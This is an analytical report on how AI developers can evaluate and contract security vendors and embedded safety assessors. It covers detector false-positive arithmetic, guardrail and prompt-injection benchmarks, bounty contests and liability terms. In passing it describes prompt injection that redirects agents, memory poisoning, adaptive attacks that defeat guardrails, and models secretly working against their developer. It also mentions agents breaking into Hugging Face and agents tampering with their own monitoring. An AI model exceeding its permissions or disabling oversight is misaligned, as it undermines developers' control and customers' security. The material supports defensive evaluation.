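In a business, the employer usually chooses the vendor. An employee who asks Claude at work about a pregnancy or a dispute with her manager may not know that a security firm's software can scan the conversation. Her employer should tell her what data each vendor receives, how long the vendor keeps it and whether the vendor's staff can read it. When someone uses a chatbot at home, the AI developer has to explain this.

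Abuse detection is the hardest case, because most of the conversations a filter flags may be harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve serious abuse. A filter that catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 900 abusive conversations and almost 100,000 harmless ones. If a vendor's staff read them all, more than 99% of what they read will be harmless. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% still leaves about 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 92% of those flagged.

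Vendors' accuracy figures can obscure this problem. According to Resilient Cyber, Cyera claims 95% precision in classifying data and scoring risks, meaning that 95% of the items it flags deserve a flag. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't apply to abuse detection, because confidential data is common in office conversations and serious abuse is rare.

A developer can have software recheck flagged conversations, show reviewers only the relevant passage at first and record who opened what. If the developer's own staff review the conversations, people still read private messages, but fewer organisations hold copies. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, even though METR has the deepest access Anthropic has announced for any outside evaluator. A vendor that asks to read customers' conversations should have to explain why it needs data that METR isn't allowed to see.

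### Why the defender should not also be the assessor

An independent assessor examines a developer's safeguards and reports on them without running them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says an assessor can either check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions or investigate the same question again with independent methods. A vendor that runs the safeguards can't do either job properly, for the reason Schneier gave against letting one firm both run and monitor security equipment.

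The two jobs also need different rules about secrecy and access. A defender should tell as few people as possible about a weakness until the client has fixed it, while an assessor is useful to the public only if it can publish unfavorable findings. An assessor needs to read widely across the platform without changing anything, but a defender needs to make changes in a smaller part of it. If one firm had both kinds of access, an intruder there could find a record of the platform's weaknesses and the means to exploit them.

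The best reasons for having the defender also assess the system are that it already knows the system and that each additional outsider gives attackers another possible way in. If the developer hires a separate assessor, the defender can share its knowledge by providing its logs and answering questions. The developer can reduce the added risk by having the assessor work on the developer's hardware.

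Assessors can also become too close to a developer. If METR suggests a repair to OpenAI's monitoring and later assesses that monitoring, it will partly judge its own advice. Payment is another concern. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor that needs the next contract still has a reason to soften its criticism. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews AI models, asks some companies to cover the costs of its assessments. METR has other sources of money and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

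### Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

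| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour and chosen staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) | Saved versions of the model, its behaviour during training and tests, and monitoring records | Reports to come, according to OpenAI |
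| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Findings, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | How models change during training, by analysing their internal workings | Internal models and training runs | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

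Most of these assessors study whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. None of them is responsible for watching for intruders, answering alerts or stopping an attack. If thieves copied the weights while Apollo was there, the theft would not breach Apollo's agreement. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, once the two agree on the scope, but it would not run the monitoring.

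Goodfire is the closest to an ordinary supplier, because it will help OpenAI correct faults during training. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

Many of the limits that reduce the risk from a vendor also make an assessor less useful. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI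 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send each other. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

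The critics are right that this isn't the access of an employee, who can normally talk to any colleague. But it is better in some respects than earlier arrangements. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June, that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. The contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 treated even an assessor's own findings about unreleased models as confidential. Apollo's agreement, by contrast, doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

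Anthropic had gone further a month earlier, announcing on 15 October that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. These exceptions protect other people's privacy and some of the most valuable secrets, while still letting METR talk to staff.

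Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified. This is a considerable change from what Reuters had reported earlier the same week, which was that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

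METR is the only organisation at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Assessors at the middle level will receive less information than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under its own rules, SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it tested and reports publicly if its access was inadequate, which gives readers some protection.

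Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against the company. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people at Anthropic will struggle even to keep up with the internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own examiners, whereas regulators choose the examiners for banks.

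GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate urgent problems. It also recommends that assessors cover model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. OpenAI's four agreements deal mostly with alignment and partly with monitoring. As OpenAI describes them, none covers whether its agents have more permissions than they need, although its agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough to include that question, but the six people involved may not have time to examine it.

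## Testing whether a vendor's product detects attacks

The developer should test how well a vendor's product detects attacks before signing a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The two most important measures are the detection rate, which is the share of attacks the product catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. A vendor can easily improve one at the expense of the other. For example, a product that flags every event has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

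### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 (0.9%) are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours a day. That would occupy about 330 analysts working the 35.4-hour average week from the cost example.

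As with the abuse filter described earlier, few alerts are real because the base rate, the share of sessions that are malicious, is tiny. Before any alert, the odds that a session is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 90% ÷ 0.1%, or 900, which raises the odds to only about 1 to 111. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm in roughly 111,000 harmless sessions.

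| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,090 | 0.09% | 16,700 |
| 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | 1,680 |
| 0.01% | 1,090 | 8% | 180 |
| 0.001% | 190 | 47% | 32 |
| 0.0009% | 180 | 50% | 30 |

A better detection rate would hardly change this. If the detector caught every attack but still wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, analysts would get ten more real alerts a day and the same 10,000 false ones. Letting the product block sessions automatically would save the analysts time, but 10,000 innocent customers a day would lose their work.

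Rechecking alerts with a second piece of software can remove most of the false ones. If there are about 10,000 false alerts and 90 real ones, a second filter that clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones leaves about 100 false and 86 real. This works only if the two filters make different mistakes. If both tend to mistake the word "password" for a sign of an attack, they will flag many of the same harmless sessions.

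The buyer also has to ask whether the vendor's false alarm rate is per call or per session. Some filters inspect every call an agent makes to the model, and an agent may make 200 calls in one session. If such a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions. False alarms probably cluster in practice, which would lower that figure, but a per-call rate can still make a product look far less disruptive than it is.

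The share of alerts that are real also depends on the guess of 100 malicious sessions, and would be larger if there were more attacks. A developer can roughly estimate its own base rate from past incidents, but the estimate will leave out any attacks that nobody noticed.

### Independent tests of guardrails

Researchers usually test guardrails on collections with nearly as many attacks as harmless prompts. On an evenly split collection, 99.9% of the example detector's alerts would be real. These tests are useful for comparing products and measuring false-positive rates, but a buyer shouldn't expect the same share of real alerts in daily use.

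Getting vendors to take part is also hard. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 products, nine of them closed-source, but could test only seven because owners of proprietary products did not participate. They used a public collection of 399 harmless and 263 malicious prompts, along with attacks and harmless requests they wrote for four imaginary applications, including a banking assistant and a tool that turns questions into database commands. Lakera Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard did best overall, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an ordinary chatbot, raised too many false alarms to serve as a filter. Palit and Woods searched for products in August 2024, so their ranking is out of date.

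LLM Guard did much worse in a later test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) measured how many attacks each detector caught while wrongly flagging no more than 1%, 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. On a hard set of 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts with suspicious wording, LLM Guard caught no attacks at the 1% limit and about one attack at the 5% limit. A simple model based on word frequencies caught 23% and 54% of them at the same limits. On a larger set of conventional attacks, however, LLM Guard caught more at the 1% and 5% limits than the models it was compared with. A vendor could truthfully advertise only this better result.

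Other filters also wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording. *NotInject*, which supplied the harmless half of the hard set, groups its prompts by how many trigger words they contain. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. This is a serious problem for an AI developer, because its engineers and many of its customers write about attacks, system instructions and passwords every day.

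The false-positive rates in other recent tests are also far too high for the example. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. Most of the rejected prompts came from a set that researchers built to provoke false alarms, but Llama Guard also rejected 11 of the 805 others. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and singled out PolyGuard-8B for keeping both kinds of error low when judging prompts. It missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. With 10 million sessions a day, Llama Guard's rate would produce about 183,000 false alarms daily, and PolyGuard-8B's about 911,000. The comparison is rough because these filters judge single prompts and look for harmful content, not hijacked agents, but their rates would have to fall more than a thousandfold to reach 0.0009%.

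In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) offers one explanation for why good scores don't carry over to new data. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained detectors that read a model's internal activity. He then measured how often they gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the proportion was 0.996. When he tested on a dataset left out of training, repeating this for each dataset, it fell to 0.912, so the detectors ranked the two prompts incorrectly about 22 times as often.

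Fomin's detectors had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Some of the collections contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a detector could score well by learning that office emails are safe. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and may benefit if buyers distrust its competitors' scores, but he has published his testing framework so others can check the result.

A filter tailored to the buyer's traffic can do better. *Fence* (2026) describes a small filter trained on examples that its developers generated from 500 real user queries. It classified 95% of the test queries correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-5.2, a much larger general model. The test had only 581 queries, and the filter's advantage might shrink if users asked for different things.

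All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, whereas a real attacker can try again after failing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a guardrail have defeated most of those tested. Fomin cites the paper as evidence that such attackers bypassed 12 recent defences.

### Managed services and threat intelligence

A managed service is harder to test than a filter because its analysts are part of the product. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known public evaluations of such services. It imitates known hacking groups on a test network and records what each vendor reports to its pretend client. In the 2024 round, it tested 11 vendors against imitations of a Chinese espionage group and a ransomware gang.

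MITRE doesn't name a winner, so vendors choose which results to advertise. CrowdStrike said MITRE had recorded its average detection time as "up to 11 times faster" than its competitors'. "Up to" means the comparison is with the slowest competitor, so the claim would be true if CrowdStrike took four minutes, its nearest rival five and the slowest vendor 44. A buyer would be better off comparing the times themselves, the number of attack steps each vendor missed and the number of messages each vendor sent the client.

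The attacks in that round targeted ordinary company systems, so a developer can't tell from them whether the vendor would notice a hijacked agent or a thief in a training cluster. A vendor may also put its best people on a test it knows is coming, and quick detection on a test network doesn't show how quickly the vendor would stop a real attack.

Many vendors also sell threat intelligence, which includes lists of internet addresses, file fingerprints and other signs of known attackers. Buyers hope to learn about attacks that free sources miss. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman and colleagues compared the lists of two leading vendors and four large free sources and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the signs appeared in both lists. When both vendors listed the same sign, one listed it an average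 of a month after the other.

Paid intelligence therefore gave buyers information they couldn't get elsewhere. But the small overlap also suggests that each vendor saw only a small part of what these groups were doing, so finding no matches on one vendor's list gave a buyer little reassurance. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, which is also a reasonable thing to pay for.

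The study is six years old and covers two vendors, so today's lists may overlap more than it found. A developer can run its own test cheaply by asking the vendor for its dated lists from the past year and searching its own old logs for matches. The useful result is the number of real attacks that the lists would have exposed before the developer's existing tools did. A long list with no such matches may just describe attackers who target other organizations.

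### Reading a vendor's own figures

On 1 September 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) launched SafeMind, a set of AI models and supporting software that looks for ways to attack a system and then writes defences. The company claimed a 29% higher detection rate, end-to-end repair that was six times faster, and 99% lower costs than "leading frontier models and open-source baselines". SiliconANGLE pointed out that CrowdStrike neither named those models nor described its method. eWEEK's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind* (2026) concluded that the figures can't serve as independent evidence of how the product performs in real use.

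The missing details could change what the figures mean. A 29% higher rate could be a rise from 10% to 12.9% or from 70% to about 90%, and some readers will take it as a rise of 29 percentage points. CrowdStrike gives no false-positive rate, so SafeMind may have caught more attacks simply by raising more alerts. The 99% saving could refer to the price of running the models or to the whole cost of finding and fixing a problem, including staff. The speed figure may also depend on how many repairs need human approval, since a system that doesn't wait for approval will finish sooner. According to eWEEK, the launch materials don't specify which repairs the system can make without approval.

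CrowdStrike's partner NVIDIA, whose open models SafeMind builds on, published a related test in much more detail. In an isolated copy of a computing system, one AI agent attacked and another wrote detection rules from the records of the attack. With NVIDIA's large model and standard software, an average of 16.5% of the rules detected the recorded attack. With a specially trained second model and better software, 41.9% did. These are percentages of rules, so they don't show what share of attacks would be caught.

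NVIDIA then tried the rules that had passed on eight new attacks of the same general kind. Five of the 11 rules from its own system (45%) detected at least one attack, as did ten of the 35 rules (29%) from a system built on an unnamed frontier model. After NVIDIA removed rules that reacted to harmless test traffic, its system's remaining rules together detected all eight attacks, and the other system's detected seven. A larger share of NVIDIA's rules worked, but the other system produced twice as many working rules. With so few rules, the difference between 45% and 29% could easily be due to chance.

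NVIDIA says it tested only one family of attacks, had too little harmless traffic to measure false alarms in real use, and would not treat the results as a general benchmark. NVIDIA also has something to sell, but a buyer can learn much more from its modest account than from SafeMind's three headline numbers.

Accuracy figures can mislead too. In 2025 CrowdStrike announced that Charlotte AI, its assistant for sorting alerts, was more than 98% accurate. Of the 10,090 alerts in the earlier example, 10,000 are false, so software that dismissed every alert would be 99.1% accurate and would miss every attack. Charlotte AI may be much better than that, but a buyer can't tell from the accuracy figure. The buyer should ask what share of the real attacks Charlotte AI dismissed.

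Accuracy was also misleading in the test from *Fence*. Before its special training, the small model classified 80% of the queries correctly, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did. A filter that labeled every query safe would have scored 80% too, because 467 of the 581 queries were safe.

Vague wording can obscure a product's performance even more than numbers can. Cato Networks (2026), an Israeli network security company, says its protections against newly disclosed software flaws have "near-zero false positives". A rate of 0.1% is also near zero, but it would produce enough false alarms to occupy 330 analysts. A useful claim includes the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the same setting, the number of attacks and harmless events the vendor used, and the versions of the products it compared.

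### What a public bounty can prove

Some vendors invite the public to attack their products. On 17 November 2026, Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, which is meant to block an AI agent's harmful actions before they are carried out. The company offered $10,000 each to the first three eligible people who could plant instructions that made a protected agent do something malicious.

A winning entry would prove that the product has a weakness, and Cato says it will use the findings to improve AgentSense. A contest without a winner would prove much less. If 100 people entered and each had a 1% chance of success, nobody would win 37% of the time, even though a determined attacker who kept trying would probably get through. Someone who finds a reliable way past the product could also earn more by using or selling the method than by collecting $10,000. To judge a contest without a winner,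 a buyer needs to know how many skilled people took part and how long they spent.

Cato's contest covers one workflow, which may be nothing like the buyer's. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a product that blocked every action an agent tried to take would never lose, even though no customer would want it.

A contest's rules can exclude the attackers who matter most. Huntr's *Inside Job*, a $15,000 contest supported by Palo Alto Networks, asked people to extract secrets from three AI agents but banned bots, scripts and other automated tools. The ban may keep the contest fair, but it also means the contest can't test how an agent would cope with an AI-enabled attack, in which software can try thousands of variations.

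A permanent bounty programme is better evidence than a short contest because people keep looking for flaws as the product changes. Salesforce, an American software company, paid more than $6.2 million in 2025 to a network of 696 hackers, who sent in over 4,000 reports of possible flaws. Cato offers $30,000 in total for its contest and has a standing policy of asking people who report flaws outside it not to seek payment. However, Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* acknowledges that rewards can attract reports of less serious flaws and that Sophos staff have to sort through many invalid reports. A bounty helps find bugs but doesn't provide a detection rate, so a buyer who wants one has to measure it.

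### An acceptance test

The developer can answer most of these questions by testing the product on its own platform before committing to it. During the test, the software should raise alerts without blocking anything, so that customers lose no work.

The harmless part of the test should be a large sample of the developer's own traffic. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a tool that stops people from opening data they have no right to see, reports no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests. That result shows with 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.22%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless sessions is about e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn = 3. To show that the rate is below 0.0009%, a developer therefore needs about 333,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

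A service with 10 million sessions a day handles about 333,000 of them in 48 minutes. But an hour's traffic isn't typical of the whole month, so the test should run for several weeks and include a weekend, a busy day and some of the developer's own security work. Staff have to examine each alert because some flagged sessions may be real attacks.

The developer should set the false-positive limit before the test starts. The vendor can use separate traffic to choose the product's sensitivity, but must keep that setting for the rest of the test. Otherwise it could use a high sensitivity to catch the planted attacks and a lower one to avoid false alarms on harmless traffic. Akinrele and Gowda similarly fixed each detector's main setting before testing it on unfamiliar data.

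The attacks used in the test should be new to the vendor. The developer's own testers or an independent firm can write them, and nobody should give the vendor copies in advance. Once the product has raised alerts on these attacks, the vendor may be able to study them in its records, so the developer should save some unused attacks for later tests.

Testers also need freedom to change their approach when the product stops them. The developer can give them a fixed amount of time, say three weeks, and record how long they take to succeed and how often they can repeat the attack. They should work on an isolated copy of the platform with harmless goals, such as getting an agent to open a marked file. They should also use automated tools, because real attackers will. If they succeed on the first afternoon, the product may still be worth buying to stop less skilled attackers, but the developer shouldn't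 rely on it to stop determined ones.

The next step is to measure what the product adds to the developer's existing protection. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced what stopped each of 90 attacks on several systems of AI agents. In the system that used GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Azure's filter stopped 54 attacks and the model safely handled the other 36. The researchers then added their own filter to two systems that used smaller models, Llama and Qwen, and it stopped all 90 attacks on each. Without the filter, Llama had resisted all 90 attacks and Qwen had resisted 84, so the filter prevented no successful attacks on the first system and six on the second.

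Suppose the developer in the example tries 300 attacks, with these made-up results:

| | Product raises an alert | Product misses the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controls stop the attack | 230 | 10 | 240 |
| Existing controls let it through | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The developer already stops 240 of the 300 attacks, so it should care most about the other 60. The product detected 40 of those, or 67%, though the vendor can accurately say that it detected 90% of all the attacks. With only 60 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 77%.

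If real attacks follow the same pattern, then of the 100 malicious sessions a day, the product will catch about 13 that would otherwise have succeeded. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, analysts will spend about 17 hours a day on false alarms. The developer can weigh those hours and the product's price against the harm the 13 sessions would do. Catching attacks that another control already stops also has some value, since that control may fail.

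The developer should repeat the test after each major change to the model or the vendor's product. A new model may be vulnerable to different attacks than the old one. Customers may also start to use it for longer and more unusual tasks, which could raise the number of false alarms. Each test should repeat some earlier attacks, so that the developer can compare results, and include some new ones. The contract can tie payment to the results.

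A vendor may object that this testing is slow and expensive. That is a fair complaint from a small firm, and the developer could pay for the test. If a firm won't allow any test, the developer would have to rely on figures like SafeMind's.

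## Contract terms and duties that stay with the developer

A vendor may pass its acceptance test and then put in less effort once it has the contract. The developer can't watch the vendor's analysts all night, so it may discover only after an intruder gets through that they close alerts unread. The vendor, in turn, can't see whether the developer's engineers install updates promptly or leave passwords in shared files. Economists call the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the loss or cannot see the effort moral hazard, or double moral hazard when both sides face it.

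### Why a refund doesn't keep both sides careful

Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) proved in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* that no refund from the vendor to the client after a breach gets the best effort from both sides.

Suppose a breach would cost the client $10 million. The yearly probability of a breach is 2% if both the client and the security firm take care, 6% if only one does and 10% if neither does. Taking care costs each side $250,000 a year and lowers the expected loss by $400,000, so both should do it, but whether they will depends on who pays after a breach.

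| What the vendor pays after a breach | Vendor's gain from taking care | Client's gain from taking care | Who takes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $400,000 | Client only |
| $5 million to the client | $200,000 | $200,000 | Nobody |
| $10 million to the client | $400,000 | $0 | Vendor only |
| $10 million to its other clients | $400,000 | $400,000 | Both |

Splitting the loss equally gives the worst result here. Each side would have to spend $250,000 to save itself $200,000, so neither does. A full refund makes the vendor careful but leaves the client no reason to be.

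The last row is the contract that Lee and colleagues recommend. After a breach, the vendor pays its other clients, and the client that suffered the breach gets nothing. The vendor and that client therefore each bear the full cost of carelessness. If the vendor has 11 clients and all of them take care, each can expect to receive about $200,000 a year from breaches at the other ten. The vendor can add the same amount to each client's fee, so on average the payments cancel out.

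Paying an outsider, such as a charity, would not work as well. The vendor and its clients would together lose money after every breach, and Lee and colleagues show that a self-interested vendor would not offer the terms that are best for everyone. The contract they propose works in theory with as few as two clients, even if a breach at one affects the other.

The contract is hard to sell in practice, because a company that has just lost $10 million would see its vendor pay the other clients. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, looked at contracts from eight security vendors and found none that involved other clients. AI developers would also object that the other clients might be their competitors. If two rival developers shared a vendor, the vendor would pay one when the other suffered a theft, so a developer that noticed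 a flaw in the vendor's product would have less reason to warn its rival.

Hui and colleagues propose a simpler contract, borrowed from the law of negligence. The vendor pays compensation only if the client took the precautions they agreed on in advance. In the example, a client that takes the precautions spends $250,000 and gets its $10 million back after a breach. If it skips them, it gets nothing back and faces an expected loss of $600,000, so it takes them. The vendor then expects to pay for any breach, so it takes care too.

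This requires someone to check after a breach whether the client took the agreed precautions. Hui and colleagues also studied compensation that rises gradually with the client's effort, but that requires a full account of what the client did. A yes-or-no check is simpler, and in their model it is more robust to mistakes in checking and to a vendor that can't pay the whole loss. The difficult part is agreeing on the precautions. A developer could start with a short list that records can confirm, such as a second login step for every account and critical updates installed within two days.

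Many of the contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed already had conditions like this, but the compensation was usually tiny. Dell SecureWorks refunded one-thirtieth of a month's charge for several services, and BT paid at most half a month's. For the vendor in the earlier cost example, which charges $1.2 million a year, those refunds would be about $3,300 and $50,000. If taking more care lowered the risk of a breach by four percentage points, the smaller refund would give the vendor a reason to spend about $130 a year on that care. These contracts are several years old, and IBM's premium service paid an amount that client and vendor negotiated beforehand. But a vendor on terms like Dell's or BT's would work hard mainly because it feared losing clients, and that fear only helps if clients find out about its failures.

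### Paying one vendor to prevent and detect

Vendors often learn about a failure before their clients do. In *Outsourcing Information Security* (2014), Cezar, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan studied contracts in which one vendor both keeps intruders out and looks for any who get in. They found that such a vendor has a strong reason not to look very hard.

For example, suppose intruders get past the vendor's defences in 4% of years, and four in ten of these break-ins are discovered without an active search, perhaps through a ransom note. The vendor could raise that to nine in ten by searching actively, at a cost of $100,000 a year. The contract fines the vendor $500,000 for every break-in that is discovered. Searching would uncover one more break-in every 50 years on average, which adds $10,000 a year to the vendor's expected fines. If finding an intruder early saves the developer $6 million, the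 search is worth $120,000 a year to the developer, but the vendor has no reason to do it because it would pay for the search and be fined more often.

The developer could offer a reward for each hidden break-in the vendor uncovers. The reward would have to be at least $5.5 million to cover both the search and the fine. The vendor would then earn about $2.3 million from the average break-in, so it would have little reason to prevent them.

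Schneier advised using a different firm for each job. A vendor that only looks for intruders pays no fine when it finds one, so it has less reason to hide the intrusion. But Cezar and colleagues found that splitting the work can turn out worse than using one vendor. In the example, a reward of $5 million would just cover the cost of the second vendor's search. If the first vendor improved its defences so that intruders got in during only 1% of years, the second vendor's expected reward would fall from $100,000 to $25,000 and it would stop searching. A single firm can also close a gap the same day it discovers how an intruder got in, while two firms may first argue about whose fault it was.

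The developer can avoid much of this by staging attacks itself and paying the vendor to detect them. It could stage 20 harmless intrusions a year and pay $10,000 for each one the vendor reports. The vendor then has a reason to keep looking and gains nothing from real break-ins. The staged attacks have to vary, or the vendor will learn to recognise them.

### Authority, speed and notice

Incentives can't settle everything, so the contract also needs to state what each party may and must do. *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from the international law firm Mayer Brown, is guidance for companies that buy AI agents. Most of it also suits a developer that hires a security vendor, since the vendor's product may itself be an agent with wide permissions.

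The contract should first settle the scope of the work and what the vendor may change without asking. Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike are in court partly over this. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers in July 2024. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's claim that CrowdStrike installed the update without the airline's knowledge or consent and did not release it in stages. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports CrowdStrike's reply that their agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems.

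An AI developer could avoid such a dispute by listing the machines the vendor may access, the actions it may take on each and the updates it must submit for testing before installing them. Giving the vendor too little authority is also dangerous, because an analyst may watch a thief copy files while trying to reach someone who can approve a response. Mayer Brown notes that human review can hinder tools that stop AI-based attacks, although it may be necessary when software makes decisions about individual consumers.

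The contract should define response time precisely. If a vendor only has to "acknowledge" an alert within 15 minutes, an automatic email meets the requirement. Averages can also hide serious failures. A vendor that responds to 99 alerts in five minutes each and to one in ten hours has an average of about 11 minutes, even if the slow response was to the theft of a model. The developer should set a time limit for every serious alert, measured from when the telemetry arrives to when the vendor contains the attack.

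Without a clause on notice, the developer may hear about an incident late or not at all. Agents make it harder to define an incident. An agent that deletes a customer's files may have followed an attacker's hidden instructions, or it may have misunderstood its task. Mayer Brown warns that the parties may disagree about whether the second case is a security incident, a product defect or simply a limit of the technology. It suggests they consider whether their definition covers four events in particular:

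- hidden instructions that redirect an agent;
- false information planted in what an agent remembers between tasks;
- an agent or user gaining more permissions than it should have;
- an agent behaving in ways its owner did not intend, even without an attacker.

The vendor should also have to report break-ins at its own company, including any that don't seem to have reached the developer. Otherwise the vendor could spend weeks investigating while an intruder uses its access to the developer's systems.

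### Information the vendor holds

After a breach, the logs may be the only evidence of who was careless. If they are stored only on the vendor's systems, the developer has to request that evidence from the party it suspects. The developer should keep its own copy where neither the vendor nor the monitored AI agents can edit it. Parker and McKinney (2026), in *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, ask what a promise of continuous monitoring means if an agent can interfere with the systems that report its behaviour. The contract can require the vendor to show, in a test, that a monitored agent can't switch off or alter the monitoring.

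Even complete logs may not establish what caused an incident. Mayer Brown points out that records of an agent's reasoning may not show whether an attack, a faulty setting or the model's own behaviour was responsible. The parties should therefore agree in advance who will investigate and who will pay if the cause remains unclear.

Even if a developer chooses a vendor carefully, the vendor may hand its night shift to another company, which then has the same access. The developer should be able to see the list of subcontractors, reject new ones and apply the same rules to all of them. It also needs to know whose AI models the vendor uses. If the vendor's product runs on other developers' models, as QuiltWorks does, and the developer sets no restrictions, records of activity on its systems could pass through a competitor's model. Mayer Brown says that plug-ins and outside data sources also give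 attackers a way to intercept what an agent sends or feed it false information.

Vendors also like to train their detectors on clients' data, which is one way they pass on what they learn from one client to others. This is riskier for an AI developer than for most companies, because its telemetry may contain file names, commands and code snippets that reveal how it trains models, and a detector trained on them may reproduce some of them for other customers. Deleting the records at the end of the contract would not remove what the detector has learned. The developer can let the vendor reuse signs of an attack, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, but forbid training on code, prompts and conversations.

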